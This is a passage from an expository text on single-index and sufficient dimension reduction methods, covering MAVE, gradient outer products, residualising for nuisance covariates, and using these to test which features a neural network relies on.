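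If the features are independent and the link is increasing, least squares gives the right sign to every feature that matters and zero to every feature that doesn't. Only the relative sizes of the weights can be wrong. If the features are dependent, the correct signs and zeros are no longer guaranteed. Let X₁ be standard normal, let X₂ = X₁³ + e with e independent noise of variance 1, and let a network compute f = X₁³ without using X₂. Least squares gives a weight of 3/7 to X₁ and 6/7 to X₂. The unused feature gets twice the weight of the used one because X₂ and the output have the same nonlinear dependence on X₁. Duan and Li trace such errors to curvature in the mean of X given the index, and derive a bound on the bias it can cause.

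### Adding the nuisance covariates

The partially linear single-index model lets the features of interest act through an index while each nuisance covariate adds a fixed amount per unit:

E[Y | X, C] = g(βᵀX) + γᵀC.

In the previous section's partially linear model, the outcome depended on the nuisance through an unknown curve and on the feature linearly. Here the roles are reversed, so the index's estimated effect can again include a curved effect of C, as in the C² example.

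Liang, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation and Testing for Partially Linear Single-Index Models*, estimate the model by profile least squares. For any candidate pair of β and γ, the method does the following:

1. Subtract γᵀC from every outcome.
2. Compute the index βᵀX for every case and draw a smooth curve through the adjusted outcomes. At each value of the index, the height of the curve comes from a straight line fitted to the cases nearby.
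3. Add up the squared distances between the adjusted outcomes and the curve.

The estimate is the pair with the smallest total. Because the curve is recalculated from the data for each candidate, the search runs only over the weights. An older method, backfitting, alternates between updating the curve and updating the weights, and can be unstable. Liang and colleagues prove that the profile estimate's errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2) and that its large-sample variance reaches the theoretical minimum for this model. The proof requires C to vary among cases with the same index. If essays with the same index always covered the same number of rubric points, the curve could absorb the effect of C, and γ would be undetermined.

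Correlation between C and X makes it harder to separate their effects on Y. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation for a Partial-Linear Single-Index Model*, handle this by residualising C on X rather than X on C. They regress Y on the residuals to estimate γ, then subtract γᵀC from Y and look for the direction of X that tracks the result. They refine both estimates in a second round.

In the earlier example with Y = 2X + 3C + noise, residualising Y alone subtracted 5C and halved the slope. The method of Wang and colleagues subtracts only 3C, the part that C adds when X stays fixed. This leaves 2X + noise, so regressing this on the raw X gives the correct slope. The method assumes that C's effect is additive and linear.

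### Estimators that follow the curve

Minimum average variance estimation, or MAVE, drops the reliance on Gaussian features. Yingcun Xia and colleagues introduced it in 2002. In the single-index case it chooses the direction β that minimises

E[(Y − E[Y | βᵀX])²],

the average variance of the outcome among cases with the same index. If the index is right, only noise remains at each value. If it is wrong, cases with the same value of the index have different expected outcomes, and the variance is larger. In the cubic example with uniform features, the ratio of 2 leaves no variance at all, and every other ratio leaves some. A symmetric link such as t² causes no difficulty either.

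The conditional mean is unknown, so MAVE approximates it with a short straight line around each case. *Enhancements of nonparametric generalized likelihood ratio test* (2015) gives the quantity to minimise, which for one direction is

Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢⱼ (Yᵢ − aⱼ − dⱼ βᵀ(Xᵢ − Xⱼ))².

Here aⱼ and dⱼ are the height and slope of the line around case j, and the weight wᵢⱼ is large when case i is close to case j. The algorithm alternates between two steps until β stops changing. It fits the lines with β fixed, using a set of small weighted regressions, and then fits β with the lines fixed, using another regression. The same algorithm can find several directions at once, so MAVE is a method of sufficient dimension reduction, which means finding the smallest set of weighted sums that keeps all the information in X about the mean of the outcome.

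A companion method uses the slopes directly. The gradient ∇m(x) of a function m is the list of its slopes in each feature at the point x. Multiplying every pair of entries in this list produces a table, the outer product of the gradient with itself, and averaging the tables over the data gives

G = E[∇m(X) ∇m(X)ᵀ].

In a single-index model, every gradient is g′(βᵀx)β, a multiple of β, so G = E[g′(t)²] ββᵀ, where t = βᵀx. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. For example, if g(t) = t² and t has mean 0 and variance 1, then E[g′(t)²] = 4 although E[g′(t)] = 0. This calculation doesn't require Gaussian features.

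When the function depends on several directions, G can be used to find all of them. For any unit vector v, vᵀGv is the average squared slope of the function along v, which is zero only if the function is flat in that direction at practically every case in the data. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues therefore span exactly the directions the function depends on.

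In statistics, m is the unknown conditional mean of Y, so the analyst has to estimate all these slopes first. The usual way is to fit a small regression around each case using all p features, but when there are many features, each case has few close neighbours. *Sufficient dimension reduction based on an ensemble of minimum average variance estimators* (2012) recommends the gradient method as a starting point because it is easy to compute and, unlike MAVE, cannot get stuck in a local minimum. A refined version of MAVE then measures closeness by the current index alone, so that each case has more neighbours. *Riemannian Stochastic Optimization for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) proves that the gradient method and MAVE give the same directions when the features, weighted by closeness, have the same spread in every direction around every case.

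Both methods detect only what affects the mean outcome. If longer essays received more variable marks but the same average mark, neither would detect length. *A Constructive Approach to the Estimation of Dimension Reduction Directions* (Xia, 2007) proposes two methods that also recover such directions. The omission is harmless for a network that always returns the same output for the same input, because that output is its own mean.

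### How much of a network one direction can describe

Suppose a network computes

f = x₁ + x₂x₃

from three independent standard normal inputs. In the essay case, x₂ might be the number of paragraphs and x₃ the average sentence length, with extra paragraphs raising the mark when sentences are long and lowering it when they are short.

The covariance of x₂ with f is E[x₂²x₃] = 0, and the same holds for x₃, so least squares returns the weights 1, 0 and 0. The two terms of f each have variance 1, so this projection explains exactly half the variance of the output. Allowing a curved link would not recover x₂ or x₃. For a direction with weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ whose squares add up to 1, the best curve explains a variance of v₁² + 2v₂²v₃², which is largest when only v₁ is nonzero. Even a perfect single-index method would therefore give zero weight to x₂ and x₃, although the network uses both.

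The gradient is (1, x₃, x₂). Its average outer product has diagonal entries E[1] = 1, E[x₃²] = 1 and E[x₂²] = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the three features have equal weight. This also shows that one direction is not enough, because the largest eigenvalue is a third of the sum of the eigenvalues, whereas in a single-index model it would be the whole sum.

We can compute a network's slopes exactly, which we can't do for nature, with the same calculation that training uses. A slope in one input holds all the others fixed, which is also how reliance is defined, so there is no confounding to subtract. A nonzero diagonal entry proves that the network relies on the feature, but a zero entry doesn't quite prove that it doesn't. If the output jumps from 3 to 4 at exactly 400 words and is flat elsewhere, the slope is zero for every essay that isn't exactly at the jump. The size of an entry also depends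 on units, so counting words in tens instead of hundreds makes the entry 100 times smaller. The method also requires the feature to be an input, so it can't be applied to word count in a network that reads raw text.

Eigenvectors are also ambiguous when their eigenvalues are equal. For f = x₁ + x₂x₃, every direction in the three-dimensional space is an eigenvector of G, so software may return any three perpendicular combinations of the inputs. Only the space they span is meaningful, not the weights within each combination.

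### Networks that find the directions in training

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that training builds something like G into a network. If W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, then W₁ᵀW₁ describes how strongly that layer amplifies each combination of inputs. They hypothesise that after training this matrix is proportional to the average gradient outer product, and that the same holds at each deeper layer with respect to that layer's inputs. They prove this for simplified training in which only one layer changes at a time. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. These networks started with first-layer weights near zero, which limits the influence of the random starting values.

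One of their experiments tests reliance directly. They trained a network on 40,000 photographs of faces to detect lipstick, and it classified 90.79% of test images correctly. The diagonal of G was large around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region picked out by G lowered it by 27.22 points, to somewhat above chance. Some of that drop may have occurred because pasted-in eyes make faces look unnatural, but pasted-in lips also do this and had little effect. Projecting the recorded lipstick labels onto the pixels could not have shown which region the network relied on, because that calculation would not involve the network.

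The recursive feature machine is a learning method based on this idea. It fits a kernel machine, a classical model that predicts from the similarity between cases, then computes G, stretches the inputs along the directions with large eigenvalues, and fits again. According to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026), researchers have applied them to tabular prediction and to monitoring and steering AI models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) recommends them as probes when more than one direction matters, because a linear probe cannot then represent the target.

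A model's gradients can reveal the right directions before the model predicts well. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, study outcomes that are polynomials in a few weighted sums of d inputs. In one of their examples, half the variance comes from a linear term in the weighted sum and half from a fourth-degree term. With d = 100, an ordinary kernel machine needs on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, cases to predict accurately. In their theory, somewhere between about 100 and 10,000 cases are enough to find the direction, because the linear term alone reveals it, even if the model misses the other half of the variance.

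Their theorem applies to inputs of +1 and −1, for which the cubic example showed that the direction may not be identified. To address this, it requires that no single input carry too much of the index. For one index, the gap between the directions of the original polynomial and those of its simplified form on the data is then of the order of the largest squared weight, so it is small when many inputs share the index evenly. In (X₁ + 2X₂)³, the second input has four fifths of the squared weight, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a small gap.

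In *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Xu and Yu (2025) restrict a network's first layer to d weighted sums of the inputs, where d is the true number of directions the outcome depends on, and leave the rest of the network free. They prove that the first layer of the network with the smallest possible error spans those directions, and that estimates from finite data converge to them. In their opening example, there are ten uniform inputs and the outcome is (x₁ − 2x₂)³ plus a little noise. The trained first layer came close to the true direction, in which the ratio of the weight on x₂ to the weight on x₁ is −2, whereas least squares would converge to a ratio of about −1.68.

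Xu and Yu also compared the network with established methods, using a distance on which 0 means perfect recovery. The results were mixed:

- For the symmetric outcome x₁⁴, with 100 cases and ten inputs, the network scored 0.135 and MAVE 0.160. With 200 cases and 30 inputs, MAVE did better (0.214 against 0.276).
- For an outcome with three directions and a sudden jump, with 1,000 cases, the network scored 0.075 and MAVE 0.924.
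- For an outcome with two directions, 200 cases and heavy noise, both scored about 1.19. Sliced average variance estimation, an older method that compares the spread of the features across slices of the outcome, scored 0.37.

*Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks* (2021) develops neural counterparts of both the gradient method and MAVE. The gradient counterpart gives an initial estimate of the directions, and the MAVE counterpart improves it while fitting the rest of the network. All this work on compressed first layers uses the network as a tool for finding directions in the data.

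### An index built into the network

NeuralPLSI goes furthest in making the direction readable. Do, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network-Based Partial-Linear Single-Index Models for Environmental Mixtures Analysis*, designed it to study how mixtures of chemicals relate to health. It is the partially linear single-index model with a small neural network in place of the unknown curve:

f(X, C) = g_θ(βᵀX) + γᵀC,

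where θ stands for the fitted values inside the network. The exposures X enter only through the index, and the network g_θ takes that one number as its input. Training adjusts β, γ and θ together to reduce the squared error. After each step, the algorithm rescales β so that its squared weights add up to 1, and flips its sign if the first weight is negative. A penalty keeps g_θ(0) near zero, so that the curve and the linear part cannot trade a constant between them. For confidence intervals, the whole model is retrained on many random resamples of the data.

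Do and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with eight exposures and three links, one straight and two curved. With 2,000 cases, the average error in each index weight was below 0.005, and the 95% intervals contained the true weight between 92% and 100% of the time. An older version of the model, which used a spline (a curve made of joined polynomial pieces) as the link, did about as well. But the exposures were Gaussian and all three links correlated with the index, so ordinary least squares would also have found the direction. The simulations show that training the curve and the index together doesn't make the index less accurate, but they don't show how well the method works with skewed or discrete exposures. With yes-or-no outcomes and only 500 cases, the coefficient of the first nuisance covariate was too low by about a third, and its 95% intervals contained the true value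 at most 60% of the time.

They then analysed 800 adults from an American health survey, relating eight substances in the blood to triglycerides, a type of fat. The covariates were age, sex and ethnicity. The largest positive weight, 0.53, was on α-tocopherol, a form of vitamin E, and the largest negative weight, −0.46, was on β-carotene. The signs of all eight weights matched those from the spline version. Do and colleagues also state that the two versions rank the substances identically by size of weight, but in their results γ-tocopherol comes fifth in the neural version and second in the spline version. Even the stable signs are weak evidence about causes. As Do and colleagues explain, the weights on vitamin E are probably positive because vitamin E travels through the blood in the same particles as triglycerides.

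However, β shows exactly which exposures the fitted model relies on, because exposures can affect the output only through the index. Unless the curve is flat, the model relies on every exposure with a nonzero weight and ignores the rest. An ordinary network has no such bottleneck. Its first layer computes hundreds of different weighted sums, and later layers can combine them and strengthen, transform or cancel any of them. For example, two hidden units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel completely, so a network can ignore a feature even if its first layer gives that feature large weights.

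Training NeuralPLSI on the same data as an ordinary network does not show which features the network relies on, because NeuralPLSI is a separate model that may predict equally well using different features. Training it to imitate the network's outputs is more relevant, but the imitation can be no better than the best single-index approximation. For f = x₁ + x₂x₃, that approximation misses half the variance and gives zero weight to x₂ and x₃, both of which the network uses.

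More indices allow a closer imitation. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, built a network called xNN that adds up several curves, each with its own index, and they suggest training it on the predictions of another model to explain that model. It can represent a product exactly, as the difference between two squares:

x₂x₃ = ¼(x₂ + x₃)² − ¼(x₂ − x₃)².

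In a simulation that included such a product, the xNN reached a mean squared error of 0.0028, of which noise alone accounted for 0.0025. Two of its curves combined to form the product. But the same product equals 0.52(0.6x₂ + 0.8x₃)² − 0.52(0.6x₂ − 0.8x₃)², up to rounding. These weights suggest that x₃ matters more than x₂, although the function is symmetric in the two. Vaughan and colleagues distinguish between explaining how an xNN reaches its output and recovering the process that generated its training data. They accept that in practice a user cannot know how far a given xNN has recovered that process.

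## Doing both steps: the theorem and a simulated test

Residualising removes the influence of the nuisance covariates, but the theory behind it assumes that the features have a linear effect. Projection allows a curved effect but does not correct for confounding. Hsiao and colleagues prove that the two steps can be combined, because residualising preserves the index even when the outcome is a curved function of it. Their proof requires much stronger assumptions than the linear case.

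### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that

Y = g(βᵀX) + h(C) + noise  and  X = a(C) + e.

Here a(C) is the conditional mean of the features, the noise averages zero at all values of X and C, and the feature residuals e are independent of C. The conclusion is that

E[Ỹ | X̃] = g̃(βᵀX̃)

for some curve g̃. The residualised outcome depends on the residualised features only through the same weighted sum, so a method that finds index directions can run on the residualised pair. The proof has four steps:

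1. Subtracting a(C) from X leaves X̃ = e.
2. The index splits into T = βᵀa(C), which C determines, and U = βᵀe, which is independent of C. So g(βᵀX) = g(T + U).
3. Let ψ(t) be the average of g(t + U) over U. Then E[Y | C] = ψ(T) + h(C), and subtracting it from Y cancels h, which leaves Ỹ = g(T + U) − ψ(T) + noise.
4. Now average Ỹ over all cases with the same residuals e. Because e is independent of C, T has the same distribution in each such group. The average therefore depends on e only through U, which is βᵀX̃.

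The new link g̃(u) is the average of g(T + u) over T, minus a constant. It is a blurred copy of g. With g(t) = t², step 3 gives

Ỹ = U² + 2TU − Var(U) + noise,

and averaging over T gives

g̃(u) = u² + 2E[T]u − Var(U).

If T averages 0, the parabola only moves down. If T averages 1, its lowest point also moves from 0 to −1. The direction β is the same in both cases, but reading the shape of the effect off the residuals gives the wrong shape. Other links change more; for example, a sudden jump becomes a gradual ramp.

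Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, describe the same problem for a single feature. Economists often sort cases into bins by the value of x and plot the average outcome in each bin. To adjust for covariates, widely used software first linearly residualises both x and the outcome. Cattaneo and colleagues show that the resulting plot does not recover the true curve when the curve is not straight and x is correlated with the covariates, even if the covariates' effects are additive. They recommend estimating the curve and the covariate effects together. Liang and colleagues use profile least squares to do this for an index.

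Blurring can also erase the link. If g(t) = sin t and T is spread evenly over a full cycle, the average of sin(T + u) is zero for every u, so the residualised outcome has no average dependence on the features. β may therefore no longer matter, even though the theorem guarantees that no other direction does. A link that always rises avoids this problem, because its blurred copy also rises.

### When the effect of a feature depends on C

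Additivity is the assumption that a neural network is most likely to violate. Suppose

Y = X₁ + C·X₂,

with both features independent of C and centred on zero. At each value of C the weights are 1 and C, so no single β describes all the cases. The residualised pair gives

E[Ỹ | X̃] = X̃₁ + E[C]·X̃₂.

The weight on X₂ is the average of C, and it is zero if C is centred, as in the earlier X·C example.

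One response is to let the direction change with C, as *Dynamic Partial Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2019) does. It adapts three established projection methods by running each one near a given value of C, with the nearest cases counting most. Both the weights and the number of directions can then vary with C. In the example, this would give weights proportional to 1 and 2 at C = 2, and to 1 and −2 at C = −2. But this kind of smoothing needs many cases near every value of C, which is unrealistic with more than a few nuisance covariates.

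An interaction alone doesn't create false positives when the residuals are independent of C and the conditional means are exact. If the expected outcome is any function of X₁ and C that doesn't depend on X₂, step 4 still averages over a C that is independent of the residuals, so the average doesn't involve X₂. An interaction can still hide a feature that matters or distort its weight. The protection against false positives depends heavily on the independence.

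### When the spread of the residuals depends on C

Residuals average zero at every value of C by construction, which was enough in the partially linear model but is not enough with a nonlinear link function.

Let C be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let X₁ = C + e₁ with e₁ standard normal and independent of C, and let Y = X₁². A second feature, X₂, has no effect on Y. It is −1 or 1 when C = −1, and −3 or 3 when C = 1, with each sign equally likely. Its conditional mean is always zero, so subtracting that mean changes nothing. The residualised outcome is

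Ỹ = 2Ce₁ + e₁² − 1.

The absolute value of X₂ determines C. When X₂ is −3 or 3, the residualised outcome is e₁² + 2e₁ − 1, and otherwise it is e₁² − 2e₁ − 1. The residualised outcome therefore depends on X₂ as well as X₁, and a method that looks for every relevant direction will include the irrelevant feature X₂.

Differences in correlation can do more damage than differences in variance. Suppose X₂ instead has variance 1 throughout and jointly normal residuals with X₁, but their correlation is 0.5 when C = 1 and −0.5 when C = −1. Running least squares on the residualised pair then gives X₁ a weight of 0 and X₂ a weight of 1. To see why, note that

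Cov(e₂, Ỹ) = 2E[Ce₁e₂] = 2 × 0.5 = 1,

whereas Cov(e₁, Ỹ) = 2E[C] = 0, and the two residuals are uncorrelated overall. All the weight goes to the unused feature. In the essay case, this could happen if longer essays had more paragraphs among the complete essays and fewer among the incomplete ones.

Many features of text cannot satisfy the independence assumption. The variance of a yes-or-no feature is p(1 − p), so if C changes the probability p that an essay has a title, C generally changes the spread of the residuals too. Counts have a similar problem because they usually vary more where their average is higher.

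Subtracting the conditional mean of the right transformation of the features avoids the problem. *Causal Effect Inference for Structured Treatments* (2021) models the outcome as a sum of products, each combining a function of C with a transformation of the features, and subtracts the mean of the transformed features given C. In the example, the transformation is the square, and Ỹ equals X₁² − E[X₁² | C] whatever the residuals of X₂ are. Since the functions of C multiply the transformed features, the model also allows interactions between C and the features. However, the analyst has to know the transformation or learn it from the data, whereas the residualised pair was supposed to work for an unknown curve.

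### When the conditional means are wrong

With p features, the residualised pair needs p + 1 regressions on C, one for each feature and one for the outcome. Hsiao and colleagues state that all of them must be correctly specified, but the proof requires less of the outcome regression. An error in that regression depends on C alone, so if the feature residuals are independent of C, step 4 turns the error into a constant. The error then makes the direction harder to estimate but doesn't bias it.

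Errors in the feature regressions do bias it. Let C, e₁ and e₂ be independent standard normal variables, with X₁ = C + e₁, X₂ = C + e₂ and Y = X₁². Suppose every regression is exact except the one for X₂, which predicts 0.9C instead of C. The residual of X₂ is then r = e₂ + 0.1C, and

E[Ỹ | e₁, r] = e₁² − 1 + 0.198e₁r.

The last term, which comes from a feature that Y does not depend on, is roughly proportional to the error in the regression. If Y were X₁ instead of X₁², Ỹ would be e₁ and the error would do no harm. In the partially linear model, errors in the X regression mattered only when squared or multiplied by errors in the Y regression, but this is no longer true when the link is curved.

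A doubly robust method uses two models and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. The residualised pair is not doubly robust, because a perfect regression for the outcome cannot make up for a bad regression for a feature.

### Averaging over C instead of subtracting

Hsiao and colleagues also propose ways to avoid the additive model. The simplest is regression adjustment, which estimates the average outcome that would result if every case had the same features x:

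1. Fit one flexible regression of Y on X and C together. Call its prediction r(x, c).
2. For each case, keep its features and combine them in turn with the nuisance covariates of every case in the data. Average the resulting predictions to get μ̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ r(x, Cᵢ).
3. Run MAVE on the original features, with these averages in place of the outcome.

For the table of eight essays, it should return 3.5 at 550 words. But no two-point essay in the table has 550 words, so the regression would have to extrapolate to predict the mark of such an essay. Regression adjustment requires either overlap or a regression that happens to extrapolate correctly, though it doesn't require additive effects or independent residuals.

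The doubly robust alternatives correct the regression's mistakes using a second model, the generalised propensity score π(x | c), which is the density of the features at a given value of the nuisance covariates. One version replaces each outcome with

ξⱼ = wⱼ(Yⱼ − r(Xⱼ, Cⱼ)) + μ̂(Xⱼ),  where  wⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ π(Xⱼ | Cᵢ) / π(Xⱼ | Cⱼ).

The weight wⱼ is large for a case whose features are unusual given its C. If r is correct, the errors Yⱼ − r(Xⱼ, Cⱼ) average to zero and the weights don't matter. If π is correct, the weighted errors correct for r's mistakes on average. Another version applies a similar correction directly to the averages, using cases with similar features.

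These methods are harder to fit because the regression r takes all the features and nuisance covariates as inputs, and π is a joint density over all the features. The residualised pair needs only separate regressions on C, which is its main advantage when there are many features.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017) proposed an earlier, more demanding method in *Semi-Parametric Causal Sufficient Dimension Reduction Of High Dimensional Treatments*. It uses four auxiliary models in two pairs, and they prove that the estimated direction converges to the true one if at least one model in each pair is correct. In one simulated comparison with 500 cases, their method's typical error in the estimated effects was 0.48, compared with 14.29 for a projection that ignored confounding. But two of the four models depend on the direction itself, so the algorithm has to refit them each time it updates β. Nabi and Shpitser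 acknowledge that this makes the method complex and computationally intensive. Hsiao and colleagues fit r and π only once, before the projection.

All the methods that average over C can miss X when its effect depends on C. If Y = X·C and C averages zero, then μ(x) is zero for every x, and even a perfect estimate of it gives X no weight. This is correct if the goal is to measure the average effect of setting X to a given value, but it is a false negative if the goal is to find out whether a network uses X.

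### The simulations

Hsiao and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of several sample sizes. There were ten features and five nuisance covariates, all normally distributed, and the outcome depended on the features only through X₁ and X₂:

4 sin X₁ + 2X₂² + X₁X₂.

Four of the nuisance covariates also affected the outcome nonlinearly. Two irrelevant features, X₃ and X₄, depended strongly on nuisance covariates that affected the outcome, so they could easily look important. The main simulation also included an interaction, 5C₅(X₁ + X₂), which a second simulation left out.

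The correct answer is the two-dimensional subspace spanned by X₁ and X₂. The error is 0 if a method finds exactly this subspace and 2 if it finds two directions perpendicular to it. Each method also had to estimate the number of directions. The average errors were:

| Method | Additive, n = 500 | Additive, n = 5,000 | Interaction, n = 500 | Interaction, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVE without adjustment | 1.159 | 1.053 | 1.292 | 1.069 |
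| Residualised pair | 0.654 | 0.120 | 1.413 | 0.676 |
| Regression adjustment | 0.238 | 0.018 | 0.447 | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust averages | 0.303 | 0.054 | 0.568 | 0.078 |
| Doubly robust outcomes (ξ) | 0.399 | 0.160 | 0.663 | 0.221 |

More data barely improved unadjusted MAVE. With the interaction and 5,000 cases, it chose three directions in every dataset. When the truth has two directions, an estimate with three has an error of at least 1, so an error of 1.069 means that MAVE nearly found the two correct directions but added a false one because of confounding.

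In the additive simulation, the residualised pair worked as the theorem predicts, under ideal conditions. The effects were additive, the feature residuals had the same distribution at every value of C, and the conditional means of the features were linear and so easy to estimate. Regression adjustment was still more accurate at every sample size. Hsiao and colleagues suggest this is because regression adjustment projects an estimate of a fixed function of the features, while the residualised outcome is noisy. Some of that noise comes from the subtraction. In the t² example, Ỹ contains the term 2TU, which varies among cases with identical feature residuals even if Y has no noise.

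With the interaction and 500 cases, the residualised pair did worse than no adjustment. The interaction doesn't bias the direction here, although Hsiao and colleagues attribute the pair's poor results to the violation of additivity. C₅ averages zero and is unrelated to the features, so the interaction cancels in step 4 and adds only noise. Its variance after residualising is 90, about four times the variance of the part that depends on the residualised features (21). Because the interaction adds only noise, the error still falls as the sample grows. With 5,000 cases, the residualised pair chose the right number of directions in 74% of datasets, up from 29% with 500.

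Neither simulation varied the spread of the residuals with C, so neither tests the assumption that lets irrelevant features in.

Regression adjustment did poorly on the smaller sample when more features mattered. In another experiment, eight of the ten features contributed equally to the two directions. With 500 cases, regression adjustment had an error of 0.982 and found only one direction in 92% of datasets. With 5,000 cases, its error was 0.114 and it always found two. Hsiao and colleagues used a neural network as the first-stage regression here because the combination of three simpler methods from the main simulation had produced large errors. They left the residualised pair out of this experiment because of the interaction.

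### Chemicals in blood and birth weight

Hsiao and colleagues then studied PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in 305 African American women in Atlanta who gave birth at term. The features were the levels of four of these chemicals, on a logarithmic scale, and the outcome was the baby's weight. The nuisance covariates were the baby's sex and the mother's age, body mass index, education, and tobacco and marijuana use.

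The method chose a single direction:

0.77 PFOS + 0.14 PFOA + 0.26 PFNA − 0.56 PFHxS.

With one direction, a feature's importance score is its squared weight, and the scores add up to 1:

| Chemical | MAVE without adjustment | MAVE with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| PFOA | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PFNA | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| PFHxS | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Adjustment moved most of the importance from PFOA to PFOS. This shows that it can change which feature appears to matter, but nobody knows the true answer here, so the change could be a correction or an error. Hsiao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the scores. The estimated curve was also mostly flat where the data were dense, and a flat curve provides little information about the direction, since any set of weights fits it equally well.

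Two other methods gave little evidence of an effect. One estimated that raising all four chemicals by a quartile lowers birth weight by 26 grams, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 78 grams to an increase of 25. The other estimated the probability that each chemical belongs in the model, and all four probabilities were below 3%. PFOS, the most important chemical after adjustment, had the lowest probability, 0.1%.

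The adjusted scores come from averaging predicted outcomes over C, not from the residualised pair, so the analysis doesn't show how that pair performs on real data.

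## Using the model's output in place of the recorded outcome

The birth-weight analysis describes babies because its outcome, Y, is their recorded weight. To study a network instead, an analyst runs every case through it and replaces Y with the network's output, f. The formulas stay the same, but some of their assumptions become easier to satisfy and others harder.

A network's output depends only on its inputs, whereas a recorded mark may also depend on things nobody measured, such as how tired the rater was. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) base their argument on the fact that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so an analyst needs no other causal knowledge to study it. They distinguish a property of something in the world from the number entered into the algorithm. For example, able pupils may write longer essays, which matters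 for explaining how raters mark, but an analyst who enters a different word count into a scorer changes nothing about the pupil.

### When X and C hold every input

Suppose a scorer's only inputs are an essay's word count, number of paragraphs and rubric points. To test word count, the analyst puts the other two in C. No unobserved variable can then confound the result, because it could affect the output only by changing an input. If the scorer ignores word count, its output is a function of C alone and the residual f̃ is zero for every essay.

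Putting all the other features in C also prevents the false positives of the previous section, where an unused feature received weight because its spread, or its correlation with another feature, changed with C. In those examples the outcome was X₁² and X₁ was a feature of interest rather than part of C, so the residualised outcome still varied. With X₁ in C as well, f̃ is zero and the unused feature receives no weight. However, each feature then needs its own analysis, which means giving up the projection step.

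Because the model's output f has no noise, two claims that are separate for a recorded outcome become equivalent. X carries information about f given C exactly when f changes with X at fixed C somewhere in the data. If X carried no such information, f would be constant at each value of C, because any variation left in f could come only from X.

E[Var(f | C)], the average variance of the output among cases with the same C, measures this. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that two common importance scores both estimate a variance of this kind when the loss is squared error. One score compares regressions fitted with and without the feature. The other replaces the feature with random values drawn conditional on the remaining features. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the residualised coefficient, but not in a variance. In the earlier X·C example,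 with X and C each of variance 1, the coefficient is 0 and this variance is 1. But if an analyst estimates the variance from the prediction errors of a regression of f on C, the estimate also includes the regression's squared error in approximating E[f | C], so it is positive even for an unused feature unless the regression is perfect.

Significance tests also become more sensitive to regression error, because a network's output has no noise to make small errors negligible, as the earlier C² example showed. A better regression for f doesn't help. Shah and Peters divide the average product of the two residuals by its standard error. If f ignores X, the residuals of f consist of regression error alone, so reducing that error shrinks the product and the standard error in the same proportion. The test's reliability therefore depends on how well X is predicted. If the true residuals of X have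 variance 1, the error in predicting X would have to be well below 0.01 with 10,000 cases.

### Inputs left out of C

Hidden confounding returns if C omits one of the model's inputs. Suppose a scorer marks essays on vocabulary alone, W, and the analyst leaves W out of C. Pupils with a wider vocabulary also write more, so essay length is X = C + W + e, where C, W and e are independent and each has variance 1. Residualising on C gives X̃ = W + e and f̃ = W. The coefficient of f̃ on X̃ is then 1/2, although the scorer ignores length. This is ordinary omitted variable bias, but it is easier to fix here than with recorded marks, because the developers have a list of the network's inputs, while nobody has a list of everything that affects a recorded mark. Adding W to C makes the coefficient zero.

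Such a list does not help when the network reads raw text, because the input is then a string of characters and word count is a property the analyst computes from it. Any other property of the text that the network responds to can confound the result if it varies with word count at fixed C. Including the whole text in C would rule this out, but the text determines the word count, so X would have no variation left.

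Reliance on length is also harder to define for text, because the analyst has to decide which edits count as changing the length. Padding a sentence and adding an example both lengthen an essay, and a network may respond to them in opposite ways.

### Conditional and interventional attribution

Researchers disagree about how to credit correlated features, even when every input is a number and the analyst has them all. Much of the dispute concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result. The analyst reveals the features of a case one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the expected output. Averaging these changes over all possible orders gives each feature's share of the difference between the case's output and the average output.

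The calculation needs an expected output when only some of the features are known, and there are two ways to define it:

- **Conditional attribution** averages f over the cases in the data that share the known values.
- **Interventional attribution** sets the known features to their values and draws the others from their overall distribution, even if the resulting combination never occurs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

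For example, let f = X₁, where X₁ and X₂ are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and take a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0, which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two features. Once X₁ is known, the expected output is 1 under both definitions, but they differ when only X₂ is known. The conditional expected output is then 0.9, because cases with x₂ = 1 have an average X₁ of 0.9. The interventional expected output is 0, because setting X₂ to 1 leaves the average of X₁ at 0.

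Conditional attribution therefore assigns X₂ 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 0.45 for X₂ and 0.55 for X₁, although the model never uses X₂. Interventional attribution assigns 1 to X₁ and 0 to X₂.

Residualising X₂ on X₁ also gives zero, even though it uses conditional means. The conditional mean of f given X₁ is f, so f̃ = 0. This matches the order in which X₂ comes last. Conditional attribution also counts the order in which X₂ comes first, when X₁ is still unknown and X₂ is informative about it. Residualising X₁ on X₂ instead makes X̃₁ and f̃ both equal to X₁ − 0.9X₂, so the coefficient on X₁ is correctly 1.

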